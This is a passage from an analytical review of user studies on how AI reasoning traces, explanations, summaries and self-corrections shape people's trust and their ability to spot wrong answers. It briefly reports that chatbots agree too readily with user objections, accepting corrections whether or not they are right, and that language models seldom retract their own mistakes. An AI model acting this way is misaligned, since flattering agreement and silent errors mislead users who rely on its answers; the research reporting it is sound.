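People accepted wrong answers much less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent, but nearly as often as when there was no explanation. The contradiction seems to have removed the explanation's persuasive effect without making people much more suspicious than they would have been of a bare answer. Seeing the mistake did no obvious harm to people's judgement here, compared with seeing a wrong answer without any reasoning. Consistent explanations did more harm because they made wrong answers more convincing.

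Seven in ten people accepted an answer even though its explanation showed it was wrong. The explanations were under 180 words, and spotting the contradictions required no specialist knowledge. Contradictions would presumably be harder to spot in longer traces.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The contradictions involved only three questions, which people may have found easier for some other reason. The contradictory explanations also contained enough information to correct the answer. Someone who read that lungs are 83% water and skin 64% could see that "skin" was the wrong answer to the question of which contains more water. A contradiction between two false claims would give readers a reason to doubt the answer without showing them the right one.

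Contradictions may also be a less reliable warning in ordinary use. The researchers got explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. A model asked to defend a false claim may contradict itself more often than one that is simply mistaken, although the researchers found these explanations similar to ChatGPT's usual responses.

When people can reply to the system, a contradiction can prompt them to investigate. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions. One wanted to know whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded, and noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for the car. They then checked the separate facts in three more exchanges and reached the right answer. Participants in the larger experiment could write down a follow-up question but never got a reply.

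Links to sources gave participants another way to find mistakes. For answers without explanations, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. Some people wrote that they had changed their answer when a source conflicted with Theta's answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, so most could notice only errors visible in the text itself.

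### Sound details that look like mistakes

People can also lose confidence in a system because it works differently from how they imagined. Before reasoning models existed, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied this in *Progressive Disclosure* with the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up scores for individual words. One version showed only the overall rating, on a dial. The other also coloured each word to show how it affected the rating.

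Before trying two versions of a program, 74 people expected the one that coloured words by importance to be slightly more accurate. After they had used both to write about an emotional experience, exactly half preferred each version, and they trusted the two equally. One person rejected the coloured version because it had marked "isolated" as unimportant, although the word expressed the most negative thought in the text. The version without colours made the same kind of mistake but did not show it.

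Hiding the details also led some users to trust an ability that the program lacked. About a quarter of those who preferred the dial wrongly believed that it considered the context of the whole passage.

In a further set of interviews, some people objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative. This was reasonable, because earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" with low mood. Showing a correct step that looks wrong can evidently reduce trust, which may also explain some of the objections to clean reasoning in Park and colleagues' experiment.

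The doctoral dissertation *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (Springer, 2019) reports a more worrying result from 41 people who each used only one version. They rated the emotion of their own writing, and the gap between their rating and the program's is a reasonable measure of the program's error. Among people who saw only the dial, judgements of the program's accuracy closely followed this measure (correlation −0.90). Among those who saw the coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small group.

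The coloured words lowered people's opinion of the program when its overall rating was about right, and raised it when the rating was well off. Springer suggests that people satisfied with the rating found mistakes they would otherwise have missed. People surprised by the rating could at least see that the program was responding to their words, and some gave it credit for getting most of them right. Seeing the workings therefore made trust depend less on whether the result was accurate.

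Springer also measured how long 53 people looked at the coloured words. They looked up to about 23% longer when the dial had surprised them. This fits Kizilcec's suggestion about students and their grades, and it means readers of reasoning traces may overlook false steps behind answers they like.

### When bad reasoning reaches the right answer

Suppose a reader notices that the AI placed Miami in California in its reasoning, but knows that its final answer is right. Rejecting that answer would be a mistake, but it might be reasonable to trust the system less on the next question, since the reader may not know the answer.

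Sun and colleagues measured how often readers accepted the answer in front of them. Park and colleagues asked about trust in similar judgements in future, so participants weren't necessarily wrong to give a lower rating even when the verdict was right. With right verdicts, hallucinations increased reports of an error by 47 percentage points and reduced average trust by 1.43 points on a seven-point scale. If only the people who noticed the hallucination lost trust, they must have lost an average of about 3 points.

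Whether a loss of trust is reasonable depends on what false steps reveal about the system. Here is a calculation with invented numbers. A user can't tell whether a system is strong, with 90% of its answers right, or weak, with 60% right, and considers both equally likely. When the strong system gives a right answer, its reasoning contains a visible false step 5% of the time. For the weak system, the figure is 20%. After a right answer with a false step, the chance that the system is strong is

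*(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.20) = 27%*

The table gives this chance for other cases, along with the chance that the next answer will be right.

| What the user has seen | Chance that the system is strong | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 75% |
| A right answer, reasoning hidden | 60% | 78% |
| A right answer, clean reasoning | 64% | 79% |
| A right answer, a false step | 27% | 68% |
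| A wrong answer, reasoning hidden | 20% | 66% |

With these numbers, a right answer reached through a false step should lower the user's expectations of the system almost as much as a wrong answer would, even though the user should still accept the answer.

But the result depends on the assumption that weaker systems make more false steps on the way to right answers. If both kinds of system made them equally often, a false step wouldn't help the user tell which kind they were using, and they should expect the next answer to be right 78% of the time. The assumption can fail, though it sounds plausible. In Jiang and colleagues' medical study, training made a model's exam answers more accurate but its reasoning worse. Someone who compared the two versions by their reasoning would have expected the less accurate one to do better.

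Experiments with planted errors can measure how much trust people lose, but not how much they should lose. Park and colleagues paired flawed reasoning with right and wrong verdicts equally often, so the flaws did not indicate whether a verdict was right. The researchers had also introduced the errors themselves, but participants had no way of knowing this and could reasonably treat the errors as signs of a poor system.

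A reader can sometimes learn more by correcting the false step and seeing whether the answer changes. Correcting Miami's location from California to Florida leaves the answer the same, but in the coat example, correcting the comparison between €57.60 and €60 adds €5 to the bill.

An answer can also be right only by luck, for example if the system misread the free-delivery limit as €65 but the mistake didn't affect the total. The same misreading would wrongly add a €5 delivery charge to a coat that costs €62 after discounts. A reader who sees the misreading has a specific reason to distrust the next answer and knows which answers to check.

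The error may also not have affected the answer. If one model reasons and another writes the summary, the summary can contain a mistake that was never in the original reasoning. In that case the reader has more reason to doubt the summaries than the answers, but can't tell from the display where the mistake came from.

Some people need the reasoning as much as the answer. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people identified architectural styles with help from an AI system. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both with the system's help and when they later worked alone. A student who copies down a right answer with a false explanation may therefore get later exercises wrong.

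## Self-correction in view of the user

The false steps in those experiments stayed in the reasoning. When a system instead withdraws a false step, the user learns both that it made a mistake and that it caught it. How much each affects trust probably depends on when the correction comes and whether the user already knew about the mistake.

### When a system can correct itself

People often correct themselves when they talk. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) sorts corrections in recordings of everyday conversation by who prompts them and how soon they come. Most speakers who correct themselves do so before they finish their turn, and others do it just afterwards or once the listener has replied. A listener who notices a problem usually raises it in the next turn.

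An AI system's corrections can be sorted in much the same way:

- **Backtracking in a trace:** the model drops €56 for €57.60 before it answers.
- **Reversal in the middle of an answer:** the answer starts with one conclusion and ends with another, like the GPT-4 answer that first named Keira and then Clarissa.
- **Correction in a later turn:** the system returns to an earlier answer unprompted, perhaps after the customer has ordered the coat.
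- **Correction after an objection:** the customer points out that €57.60 is below the €60 limit, and the system agrees.

Backtracking in a reasoning trace has no close equivalent in conversation, because listeners don't normally hear what a speaker considered and rejected before speaking. But Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers sometimes "repair" talk that contains no audible mistake, and a "wait" in a trace similarly doesn't always mark a real change.

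The "preference" in their title describes how conversation is organised. It isn't evidence that listeners think better of people who correct themselves.

### Credit for checking or blame for the mistake

A user may take a correction as a sign that the system is good at checking its work. The same correction may also reveal a mistake that the user would never have noticed. These two readings predict different effects on trust, compared with a system that gives the same final answer without a visible correction or, in the last two cases, leaves its mistake standing:

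| Event | If users mainly give credit for checking | If users mainly react to the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking in a trace | Trust rises, because the check worked before the answer | Trust falls, over a mistake that never reached the answer |
| Reversal in mid-answer | Trust rises a little, because the check came late but in time | Trust falls further, because the mistake was already part of the answer |
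| Correction in a later turn | Trust rises, because the system rechecked its work unprompted | Trust falls most, because the user might never have found out |
| Correction after an objection | Little change, because the user did the checking | Little change, because the user already knew |

Either reaction could be reasonable. It depends on how much better good systems are than poor ones at catching their own mistakes. Imagine a system that is equally likely to be good, with mistakes in 10% of its answers, or poor, with mistakes in 40%. The user can't spot mistakes unaided. If the good system catches half of its mistakes and the poor one a tenth, they correct themselves in 5% and 4% of their answers. After a self-correction, the chance that the system is poor is therefore 4 ÷ (4 + 5), or 44%. The last column shows what happens if both systems catch half:

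| What the user sees | Chance that the system is poor, if good systems catch more | Chance that the system is poor, if both catch half |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, and nobody else checks | 50% | 46% |
| The system corrects itself | 44% | 80% |
| Somebody else reports a mistake that the system missed | 88% | 80% |

If good systems catch a larger share of their own mistakes than bad systems do, a self-correction is mildly reassuring, even compared with no correction. If good and bad systems catch the same share, a self-correction is as bad a sign as a correction by someone else. Self-correction doesn't look worse than outside correction in either case, so an experiment that compares only those two can't establish whether self-correction lowers trust.

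### Corrections made straight away

The best evidence on immediate corrections comes from typing errors. In one experiment in *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein et al., 2024), 518 people chatted with an agent that asked them personal questions. Nobody told them that the agent was a simple program. With some participants, it typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking", then sent the right word in its next message. With others, it left the typos uncorrected or made none.

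People rated the agent's humanness at 4.07 out of 7 when it corrected its typos, 3.50 when it didn't and 3.45 when it made none. The correction made the agent seem more human, while the typos alone had no detectable effect. In another experiment, people watched an agent's greeting appear line by line, and a corrected typo had a similar effect even when they knew the agent was a chatbot (3.25 against 2.53). They also expected agents that corrected a typo to be more helpful. In the first live-chat experiment, however, the difference in expected helpfulness was small enough to be due to chance.

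People don't expect this. In a pilot study, 403 participants predicted that customers would be considerably less interested in dealing with an agent that made and corrected typos than with one that made none.

These results are encouraging for self-correction, but an agent can seem human and helpful without being trusted to give right answers. A typo is also very weak evidence of whether an agent understands a phone bill. Bluvstein and colleagues write that it is unclear whether incorrect information would have the same effect.

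Their manipulation check also supports the idea that corrections reveal mistakes. When the agent left its typos uncorrected, 66 of 173 people (38%) failed to identify them, compared with 23 of 156 (15%) when it corrected them. Revealing a typo did the agent no harm, but revealing a more serious mistake, such as a wrong drug dose, might have.

Bluvstein and colleagues relate their findings to the pratfall effect, in which a small blunder makes a capable person more likeable. In *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (1966), Aronson, Willerman and Floyd found that a blunder made people like someone of superior ability more and someone of average ability less. Averaged over both, the blunder had no significant effect on liking.

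This result doesn't show that a strong AI system benefits from showing its mistakes or that a weak one suffers, because the experiment measured liking, and people can like someone without trusting their calculations. The kind of blunder also matters. *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction* (Jones, 1987) separates blunders that are peripheral to the skill on show from those that are central to it. The spilled coffee in the best-known demonstration was peripheral, and typos in a customer-service chat are closer to that kind. A false step in a calculation is central to what the user wants from the system, so the pratfall effect is a poor guide to how people will react to it.

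### Corrections in a later turn

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested what happens when a chatbot says something false about health and the correction comes later. They recruited 120 people to chat for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their lives and shared invented tastes of its own. During a conversation about health, Drew made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a webpage. They then rated Drew on seven-point scales:

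| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 points |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 points |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 points |

Drew seemed more trustworthy and expert after correcting itself than after either kind of outside correction, and all these differences were statistically significant. Belief in the false claim fell by similar amounts in the three groups, but the groups were so small that the true difference between Drew's correction and Dr. Kerry's could be as large as about a point.

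Sen and Lee assigned 40 people to each of the three groups, but the degrees of freedom in their tests (2 and 99) imply that they analysed only 102 of the 120. The correlations reported for each group imply 33 people with Drew's correction, 33 with Dr. Kerry's and 36 with the webpage. The main text doesn't explain what happened to the other 18. Their absence could matter if, for example, people annoyed with Drew were more likely to drop out.

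Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction was the only method that fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but their design can't establish this. Every participant heard a false claim and then learned that it was false, so there was no group in which Drew made no error and none in which the error went uncorrected. Drew's score of 5.59 might be as high as it would have been without the error, or it might have fallen from, say, 6.2. Sen and Lee themselves note that self-correction did not fully restore trust for some participants. The experiment does show that a chatbot whose error will be discovered anyway does better to correct it than to leave the correction to someone else.

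Even that advantage may have less to do with Drew admitting its mistake than it appears. Participants may have given credit to whichever chatbot explained the facts. In the correction discussion, the chatbot asked for the participant's reasons and challenged them with evidence, so leading it gave Drew another chance to seem well informed. Participants who received Dr. Kerry's correction rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59, almost the same as Drew's rating when it corrected itself.

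Participants' comments suggest that some of them cared whether Drew admitted its mistake. One wrote that Drew's willingness to check its statements made it "appear more honest". Another, who heard the correction from Dr. Kerry, concluded that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie. Rapport also seems to have made Drew's own correction more persuasive. Among participants who received that correction, those who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). The other two groups showed no such pattern.

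### What correcting costs compared with silence

*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on news corrections, included an uncorrected group, which Sen and Lee's experiment lacked. It showed 2,862 Americans a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for ISIS. The CBC had run this man's story in real life and later retracted it. In a second feed, some participants saw the CBC retract the story, some saw a third party question it, some saw both and some saw neither.

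| What the second feed contained | Still believed the claim | Trust in the CBC, compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.3% | |
| A third party's doubts | 53.2% | 0.06 lower |
| The CBC's retraction | 19.0% | 0.11 lower |

The retraction worked very well as a correction but slightly lowered trust in the CBC, by about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. In standard deviations, the accuracy of people's beliefs rose by 0.91 and trust fell by 0.12. When participants saw both messages, trust fell by 0.14 or 0.17, depending on which came first, and their beliefs improved less than with the retraction alone.

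Most people who saw no correction still believed the story, so their trust in the CBC rested partly on a report they didn't know was false. They are the relevant comparison group for a mistake nobody would otherwise have noticed, and here learning of the mistake lowered trust by more than any credit for the correction raised it. That loss wasn't necessarily bad, since someone who learns that an outlet published a false story has some reason to trust it less.

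Dan Gillmor, one of the researchers, had expected the opposite. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, News Co/Lab's article about the results, he recalls predicting in a book that corrections would lead audiences to "believe you less but trust you more". His co-author Brendan Nyhan argues in the article that outlets should still admit errors, because they also lose trust when a third party raises the problem, and their readers end up less well informed.

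Unlike Drew, the CBC gained no advantage from correcting itself. Trust fell slightly more after its own retraction than after the third party's doubts, although the difference could be due to chance. But the third party only questioned the story's source, while the CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short. In Drew's case, the outside critics were as convincing as Drew. If the third party had shown conclusively that the CBC's story was false, trust might have fallen further than after the retraction.

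Trust in the CBC fell most among people who had the most trust in the media generally. If the same is true of AI systems, the users who rely on them most would react most strongly to a correction, and they may also be the least likely to have found the mistake themselves.

Unprompted corrections may be uncommon. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that language models could retract their own wrong answers but seldom did. Experiments that changed the models' internal activity showed that retraction depended on whether a model internally represented its answer as correct. Users therefore can't treat the absence of a correction as evidence that the system has verified its answer, since it is least likely to retract mistakes it represents as correct.

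### Corrections after the user objects

A user who points out a mistake has already done the checking, so when the system agrees, the main thing left to learn is whether it agreed because the user was right. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users too readily. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what users write about ChatGPT, some users complained that it accepted their corrections whether or not the corrections were right. Only 1.29% of the discussions included reports that sycophancy had damaged trust, but the problem was serious for people who wanted an accurate analysis, one of whom wrote that they could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluation.

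Suppose the customer with the coat wrongly objects that discounts of 20% and 10% make 30%, so the coat must cost €56. If the system agrees with this too, its earlier agreement about the delivery charge was little evidence that the customer was right. A system that accepts 95% of justified objections and 80% of mistaken ones is only about 1.2 times as likely to agree when the user is right as when the user is wrong. Trust should then depend on how the system responds to mistaken objections, which most users have no reason to make on purpose.

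The nearest experiment concerns opinions. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that started with a balanced overview. For half of them it then shifted towards the participant's view, and for the other half it stayed balanced. It also either praised the participant or kept a neutral tone. People rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale:

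| Tone | Chatbot stayed balanced | Chatbot moved towards the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| With praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

In Sun and Wang's study, a chatbot that changed its position to agree with the user seemed less authentic if it also praised the user, but more authentic if it didn't. How authentic it seemed affected how much people trusted it. Sun and Wang see a danger in the version without praise, because people trusted it more just for agreeing with them.

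Nobody in this experiment caught the chatbot in a factual error, so the experiment is only indirectly relevant to corrections. It suggests that a system may lose credibility if it answers an objection with "You're absolutely right, what a great point!" instead of a plain correction. It also suggests that a system could gain trust by plainly giving way to a wrong objection. To test this, researchers would need to have people raise both right and wrong objections, then compare trust in a system that always gives way with trust in one that gives way only when the objection is right.

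### Backtracking when the answer stays the same

Backtracking is the self-correction that users of reasoning models see most, but the evidence for its effect on trust is the weakest. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025) reported in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* that users had noticed traces full of self-doubt followed by overconfident answers, and that this seemed more honest and so built trust. They gave no source or measurement, and they did not separate the effects of the doubt, the contrast with the answer, and the novelty of seeing a trace at all.

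As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to vary the backtracking in a trace while keeping the answer the same. Several come close:

- Palod and colleagues showed people the same answers with a trace, with a summary or with nothing. The answer stayed fixed, but a trace differs from a bare answer in far more than its reversals.
- *ReTrace* (2025) compared raw traces with two visual layouts of them. Some participants said that repeated self-checks and hesitation made them doubt more, but most of the others linked their trust to understanding the reasoning better. The questions were easy, and people judged 16 or 17 of every 18 answers correctly in each version.
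- *Watching AI Think* (2026) varied whether a chatbot's visible thinking was emotionally supportive or expert in tone. Participants tended to see the time spent thinking as effort, which could make a long trace with several reversals look diligent.
- In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), trust was slightly higher when a language model refined its plans, at 4.45 out of 7 compared with 3.85 by the end. The difference was not statistically significant, and refining a plan can also change how good it is.

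The missing experiment would start with real traces, half of them leading to right answers and half to wrong ones. The researchers would first have to find the backtracking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as a point where the model abandons or corrects an idea, calculation or approach and adopts a new one, and gives a prompt with which a language model can list those steps. The researchers could then edit each trace into several versions with the same final answer:

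| Version | In the coat example | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | €56, then "Wait", then €57.60 | The effect of a real reversal |
| Direct | €64, then €57.60 | The same reasoning without a reversal |
| Direct, same length | As above, with extra detail about the two discounts | Whether length explains the effect |
| Empty hesitation | €57.60, then "Wait", then €57.60 again | Whether the wording matters without a change |

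The direct version with extra detail, which matches the original's length, is necessary because removing a reversal also shortens the trace, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations alone made people more confident. People should trust the original more than this version if they give credit for checking, and less if they mainly react to the mistake. Participants should also say whether they noticed the reversal, since many may skim past it.

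As well as collecting trust ratings, the researchers would need to record how often people accepted the right and the wrong answers in each version, then tell them which were right and ask about trust again. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of right answers from 80% to 75%, they would need about 1,100 judgements of right answers for each version. That is roughly 275 people per version if each judges four right answers, and more if the same person's judgements tend to agree.

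Preparing every trace both with and without reversals would make it possible to measure how people react to them, but it would also remove any natural link between reversals and wrong answers. A further group should therefore see unedited traces, with reversals wherever the model produced them. If that group told right answers from wrong ones better than people who saw only versions without reversals, the reversals would be helping them, even if their average trust was lower.

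## Whole traces, summaries and telling right answers from wrong

Users usually see hedges, reversals and false steps together, scattered through a long trace, or don't see them at all because a summary leaves them out. Experiments that compare whole displays can't isolate the effect of any one of these, but they are closer to the choice companies face between showing the full trace, a tidy summary or only the answer.

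### Judging answers that readers can't check

Palod and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their school-leavers judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They had studied these subjects but mostly couldn't solve problems this hard, so they had to rely on whatever came with the answer. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

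The paper reports recall, which here means the share of right answers that people accepted, and accuracy, the share of all their judgements that were correct. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. This gives

*share of wrong answers accepted = 1 − (2 × accuracy − recall)*

With traces, recall was 76.0% and accuracy 60.4%, so people accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. With the answer alone, the figures were 60.9% and 53.8%, so they accepted about 53%. The same calculation for every group gives:

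| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

People who read traces accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read arguments on both sides did.

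Palod and colleagues describe their results differently. In the abstract, they call traces "persuasive but not informative" and write that traces make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They add that only the display with arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong. But in another table, apparently based on a slightly different sample, people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with traces and 54.2% with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues also say in the introduction that traces significantly increased false trust, but by the paper's figures, 41.9% of the answers that trace readers accepted were wrong, compared with 47.3% for people who saw only the answer.

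The abstract is right that traces did not protect people from wrong answers, since people who saw traces still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. People shown arguments on both sides accepted somewhat fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. Someone who would lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer could reasonably prefer that display, even though people told right answers from wrong equally well with both.

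None of these differences is well established. The paper reports no significance tests for them. A rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent puts the benefit of traces over the bare answer between −6 and 33 points of discrimination, and the range is the same for arguments on both sides. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that traces help, and no real support for the claim that they make people worse at judging answers.

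The effect may also depend on what the reader knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves. Their judgements were then correct this often:

| Participant's view of the problem | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80% | 64% | 79% | 62% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47% | 62% | 52% | 64% |
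| Could not solve it | 47% | 59% | 57% | 57% |

People who couldn't solve the problem did no better than chance when they saw only the answer, and did best when they saw the full trace. Those who thought they already knew the answer did worse with a trace than without one. Few people were in this second group, and the 64% could represent as few as 11 judgements, so this finding needs a larger test.

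### Traces that seem unhelpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached the answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, 64.0% of the summaries and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though only the traces contained the text that R1 generated before answering.

The percentages in the paper are detailed enough to work out how often people accepted answers in each case:

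| Display | Helpful: right accepted | Helpful: wrong accepted | Unhelpful: right accepted | Unhelpful: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |
| Summary | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| For and against | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. Nearly all of this group's ability to tell right answers from wrong came from cases where they found the trace unhelpful. People given arguments for and against instead could tell right answers from wrong only when they found the arguments helpful.

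So a trace that seems to make sense can be as persuasive as Palod and colleagues fear, while a confusing one may be a useful warning. By the same calculation, 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of those with helpful ones. The difference is modest, but people didn't simply reject every answer whose trace confused them, and still accepted about half of the right ones.

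Participants judged the answer before they rated the reasoning, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer. The study also didn't record what put people off, which could have been visible doubt, an obvious mistake or just the length of the text.

### Arguments for and against

The display with arguments on both sides deliberately shows possible weaknesses in an answer. For each answer, the researchers asked DeepSeek's V3 model for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might not. They compare this to peer review, where an editor reads about a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding whether to publish it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists "evaluative AI", a name for displays of this general kind, among the methods that reduce overreliance by making people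 consider the evidence for themselves.

Every answer came with a case against it, so people could not treat the presence of criticism as a sign of error, the way they could treat a hedge that appears mostly on wrong answers. Any help had to come from how convincing the criticism was.

The paper's worked example, an integral that R1 solved correctly, shows how this might happen. The case against the answer lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but identifies none in the solution. Criticism of a right answer must be either hypothetical, like this, or false. If the answer is wrong, the model may find an actual mistake. A careful reader could notice the difference, but the study didn't test whether readers did.

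The one-sided explanation is the fairest baseline for measuring what the criticism added, because the same model wrote both displays. When the case against the answer was included, people accepted wrong answers 11 points less often and right answers 7 points less often. Discrimination therefore rose by only about 4 points, so the criticism mainly made people more cautious in general. The one-sided explanation had made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, much as explanations did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

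Exposing a system's weaknesses can also lower people's trust in it without changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an AI system's answers about research papers into claims and the evidence for them. Its 26 participants trusted the language model 0.44 standard deviations less than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly. *PaperTrail* suggests that some participants had too little time to edit the AI's text. If so, they may have noticed problems that they could not act on.

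### More trust without better scores

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 adults in the United States ten logical reasoning problems to solve with an AI system's help. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could then ask it anything else. The researchers chose problems on which the models were right half the time, so participants could gain by spotting which answers to follow.

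| | Answer alone | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |

The comparison between the answer alone and the summary is cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust by about a fifth of a point, but the score stayed the same.

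The summary didn't make people better at judging whether their own answers were right either. Participants rated their confidence in each of their answers from 0 to 100. Their confidence was about 6 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, with or without a summary. With full traces the difference was about 5 points, and the three groups did not differ reliably.

Participants who saw full traces had higher trust but lower scores. They solved 0.72 fewer problems on average than those who saw only answers, and their average score was close to the 5 out of 10 that the model achieved alone. In their comments, 35% described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group, while 21% described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's reasoning, compared with 29% of the summary group. About one in ten found the traces a burden, and some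 asked the model to shorten them.

### Processing fluency

Fernandes and colleagues explain their results partly by processing fluency, which is how easy information feels to take in. According to this account, readers mistake the ease of following a smooth argument for understanding, and conclude that the argument is sound and that they have the problem right. Because this ease comes from the writing, a fluent argument for a wrong answer can have the same effect.

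The evidence for this is indirect. Both kinds of reasoning display made people enjoy the system more, as measured by ratings of qualities such as interest and excitement. People who enjoyed it more also overestimated their scores more, even after the researchers controlled for their trust in the system. Trust no longer predicted overestimation once the researchers controlled for enjoyment.

But interesting text isn't necessarily easy to read, and the study did not measure fluency itself. Participants rated their enjoyment and estimated their scores at the end of the session, so believing they had done well could also have led them to rate the session as more enjoyable. The estimates also imply a small effect, with the reasoning display increasing overestimation through enjoyment by only about 0.14 problems out of ten.

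Fluency is an even less convincing explanation for the results with full traces, because seeing them did not make people think they had done better. This group expected almost exactly the same score as the others but scored lower. As a result, they overestimated their scores by the most, 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for people who saw only answers.

The traces may not have caused the result. GPT-5 doesn't show its full reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. They matched the two models' performance on the ten problems, but the models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote and how well they answered follow-up questions. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer, while the summary group saw the reasoning and answer together. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped people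 by giving them time to think first, which would mean that traces do more harm than the experiment measured. That is plausible, but it doesn't address the possible differences between the models.

The participants in the two experiments also differed in how well they could do without the AI. Fernandes and colleagues' participants could outperform it, so following it more closely would lower their scores. Most of Palod and colleagues' participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had little to lose by following it. The few who thought they knew the answer did worse with traces, as the law-test participants did. A full trace may therefore be most useful to people who can follow it but couldn't solve the problem without it.

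### Readable reasoning and checkable reasoning

People find summaries easier to read than whole traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed four groups of 25 people questions about which events happened at the same time, along with an answer and one kind of reasoning per group. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of R1's traces at 3.46 and their understanding of summaries of under 100 words at 4.55. They also found the traces more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.87) and more frustrating (4.58 against 2.04).

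The researchers also trained four small models on the different kinds of text, and R1's traces produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. Those traces were also the worst for people to read, which is less surprising given that they weren't written for readers. But participants rated only how clear, complete and demanding the reasoning was. They did not have to decide whether an answer was right, and a display can be pleasant to read while hiding information that would have led someone to reject the answer.

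Lim and colleagues found that the layouts people like are not always the ones that help them check. They showed 50 people six formats, four of which set out the reasoning in these ways:

| Format | Chose it as their favourite | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
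| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people found the planted error far more often in plain steps. They also said they would rely on plain steps the most, so trust and ease of checking went together. Judging by the percentages, people raised about 2 false alarms in 26 sound traces with plain steps and 5 in 26 with the plan, counts small enough to make the difference uncertain.

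GPT-5 wrote all of this reasoning on request, in about four steps on average and without the detours of an R1 trace, so the result doesn't support showing raw traces. The plain format is more like a very good summary, short enough to read but with every calculation included. Many summaries give only an outline, and a reader who sees only that the model "checked the delivery rule" can't find a false comparison in that check.

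### What a summary removes

A summary that leaves out a model's stumbles can raise trust without good reason if those stumbles were signs of error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and its traces contain an obvious stumble, such as an abandoned approach, for 30% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

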